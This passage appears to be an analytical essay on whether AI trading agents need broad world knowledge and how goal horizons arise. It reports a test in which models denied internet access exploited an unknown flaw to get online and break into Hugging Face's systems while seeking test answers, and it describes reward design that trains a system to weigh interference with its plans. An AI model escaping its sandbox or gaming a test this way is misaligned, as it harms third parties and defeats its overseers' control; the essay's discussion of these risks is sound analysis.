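Restricting what a trading agent can do makes knowledge less valuable to it. If an agent has to close all its positions every evening, it has little use for the fact that a mine will shut in two years, unless other traders are about to learn it too. An owner who wants a narrow trader can therefore restrict its actions, which removes much of its reason to learn about the world.

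But a permission is only useful if the agent keeps to it. Brunnermeier describes a cybersecurity test that OpenAI reported in July 2026. The models in the test weren't supposed to have direct access to the internet. While looking for the test's answers, they found a previously unknown flaw in the software around them, got online and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Their goal was short-term and limited, but they had broad knowledge and went well beyond what the testers had intended.

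A system's goals can also become longer-term than its developer planned. Suppose a firm rewards a trading system for each day's profit. The system may learn to sell insurance against market crashes, which earns a little on most days but loses a great deal on a few. When the firm notices, it might judge the system on its results over a year instead. That would discourage selling the insurance, but it would also train the system to take into account what happens a year ahead, including whether anyone interferes with its plans. Barak and Edelman's hope that most useful AI can have short-term goals depends partly on finding better ways to correct such problems.

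### Necessity and incentive

The claim that excelling at a real-world task requires modeling the whole world could mean that no trader can excel without such a model. High-frequency trading provides several counterexamples, and one is enough to refute the claim in this form. The best latency arbitrage firms win their races with a few prices and very fast equipment.

A defender of the claim could reply that excelling means making as much money as possible in any way, and that a firm winning races worth £2 each falls far short of that. This makes the claim more plausible, but only by replacing trading with a much larger task that includes founding companies. Even then, an agent would need to understand the parts of the world that affected its plans. It could ignore most of the rest and rely on others for much of what it couldn't ignore.

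As a claim about incentives, it says that a trader who wants more profit has a reason to keep learning about the world. This is much closer to the truth, but the reason lasts only while

$$\text{extra profit} > \text{cost of data} + \text{cost of processing} + \text{cost of mistakes}.$$

Better AI lowers the cost of processing information and probably the cost of mistakes, so it should push traders towards wider information. It doesn't necessarily raise the extra profit from that information, which may even fall when rivals have the same AI. The $1 million agent would run out of sources worth adding quite early, because it has little money to trade with and one exchange to trade on. The $1 trillion agent would keep adding sources for much longer, since a fact that improved its annual return by a hundredth of a percentage point would be worth $100 million a year.
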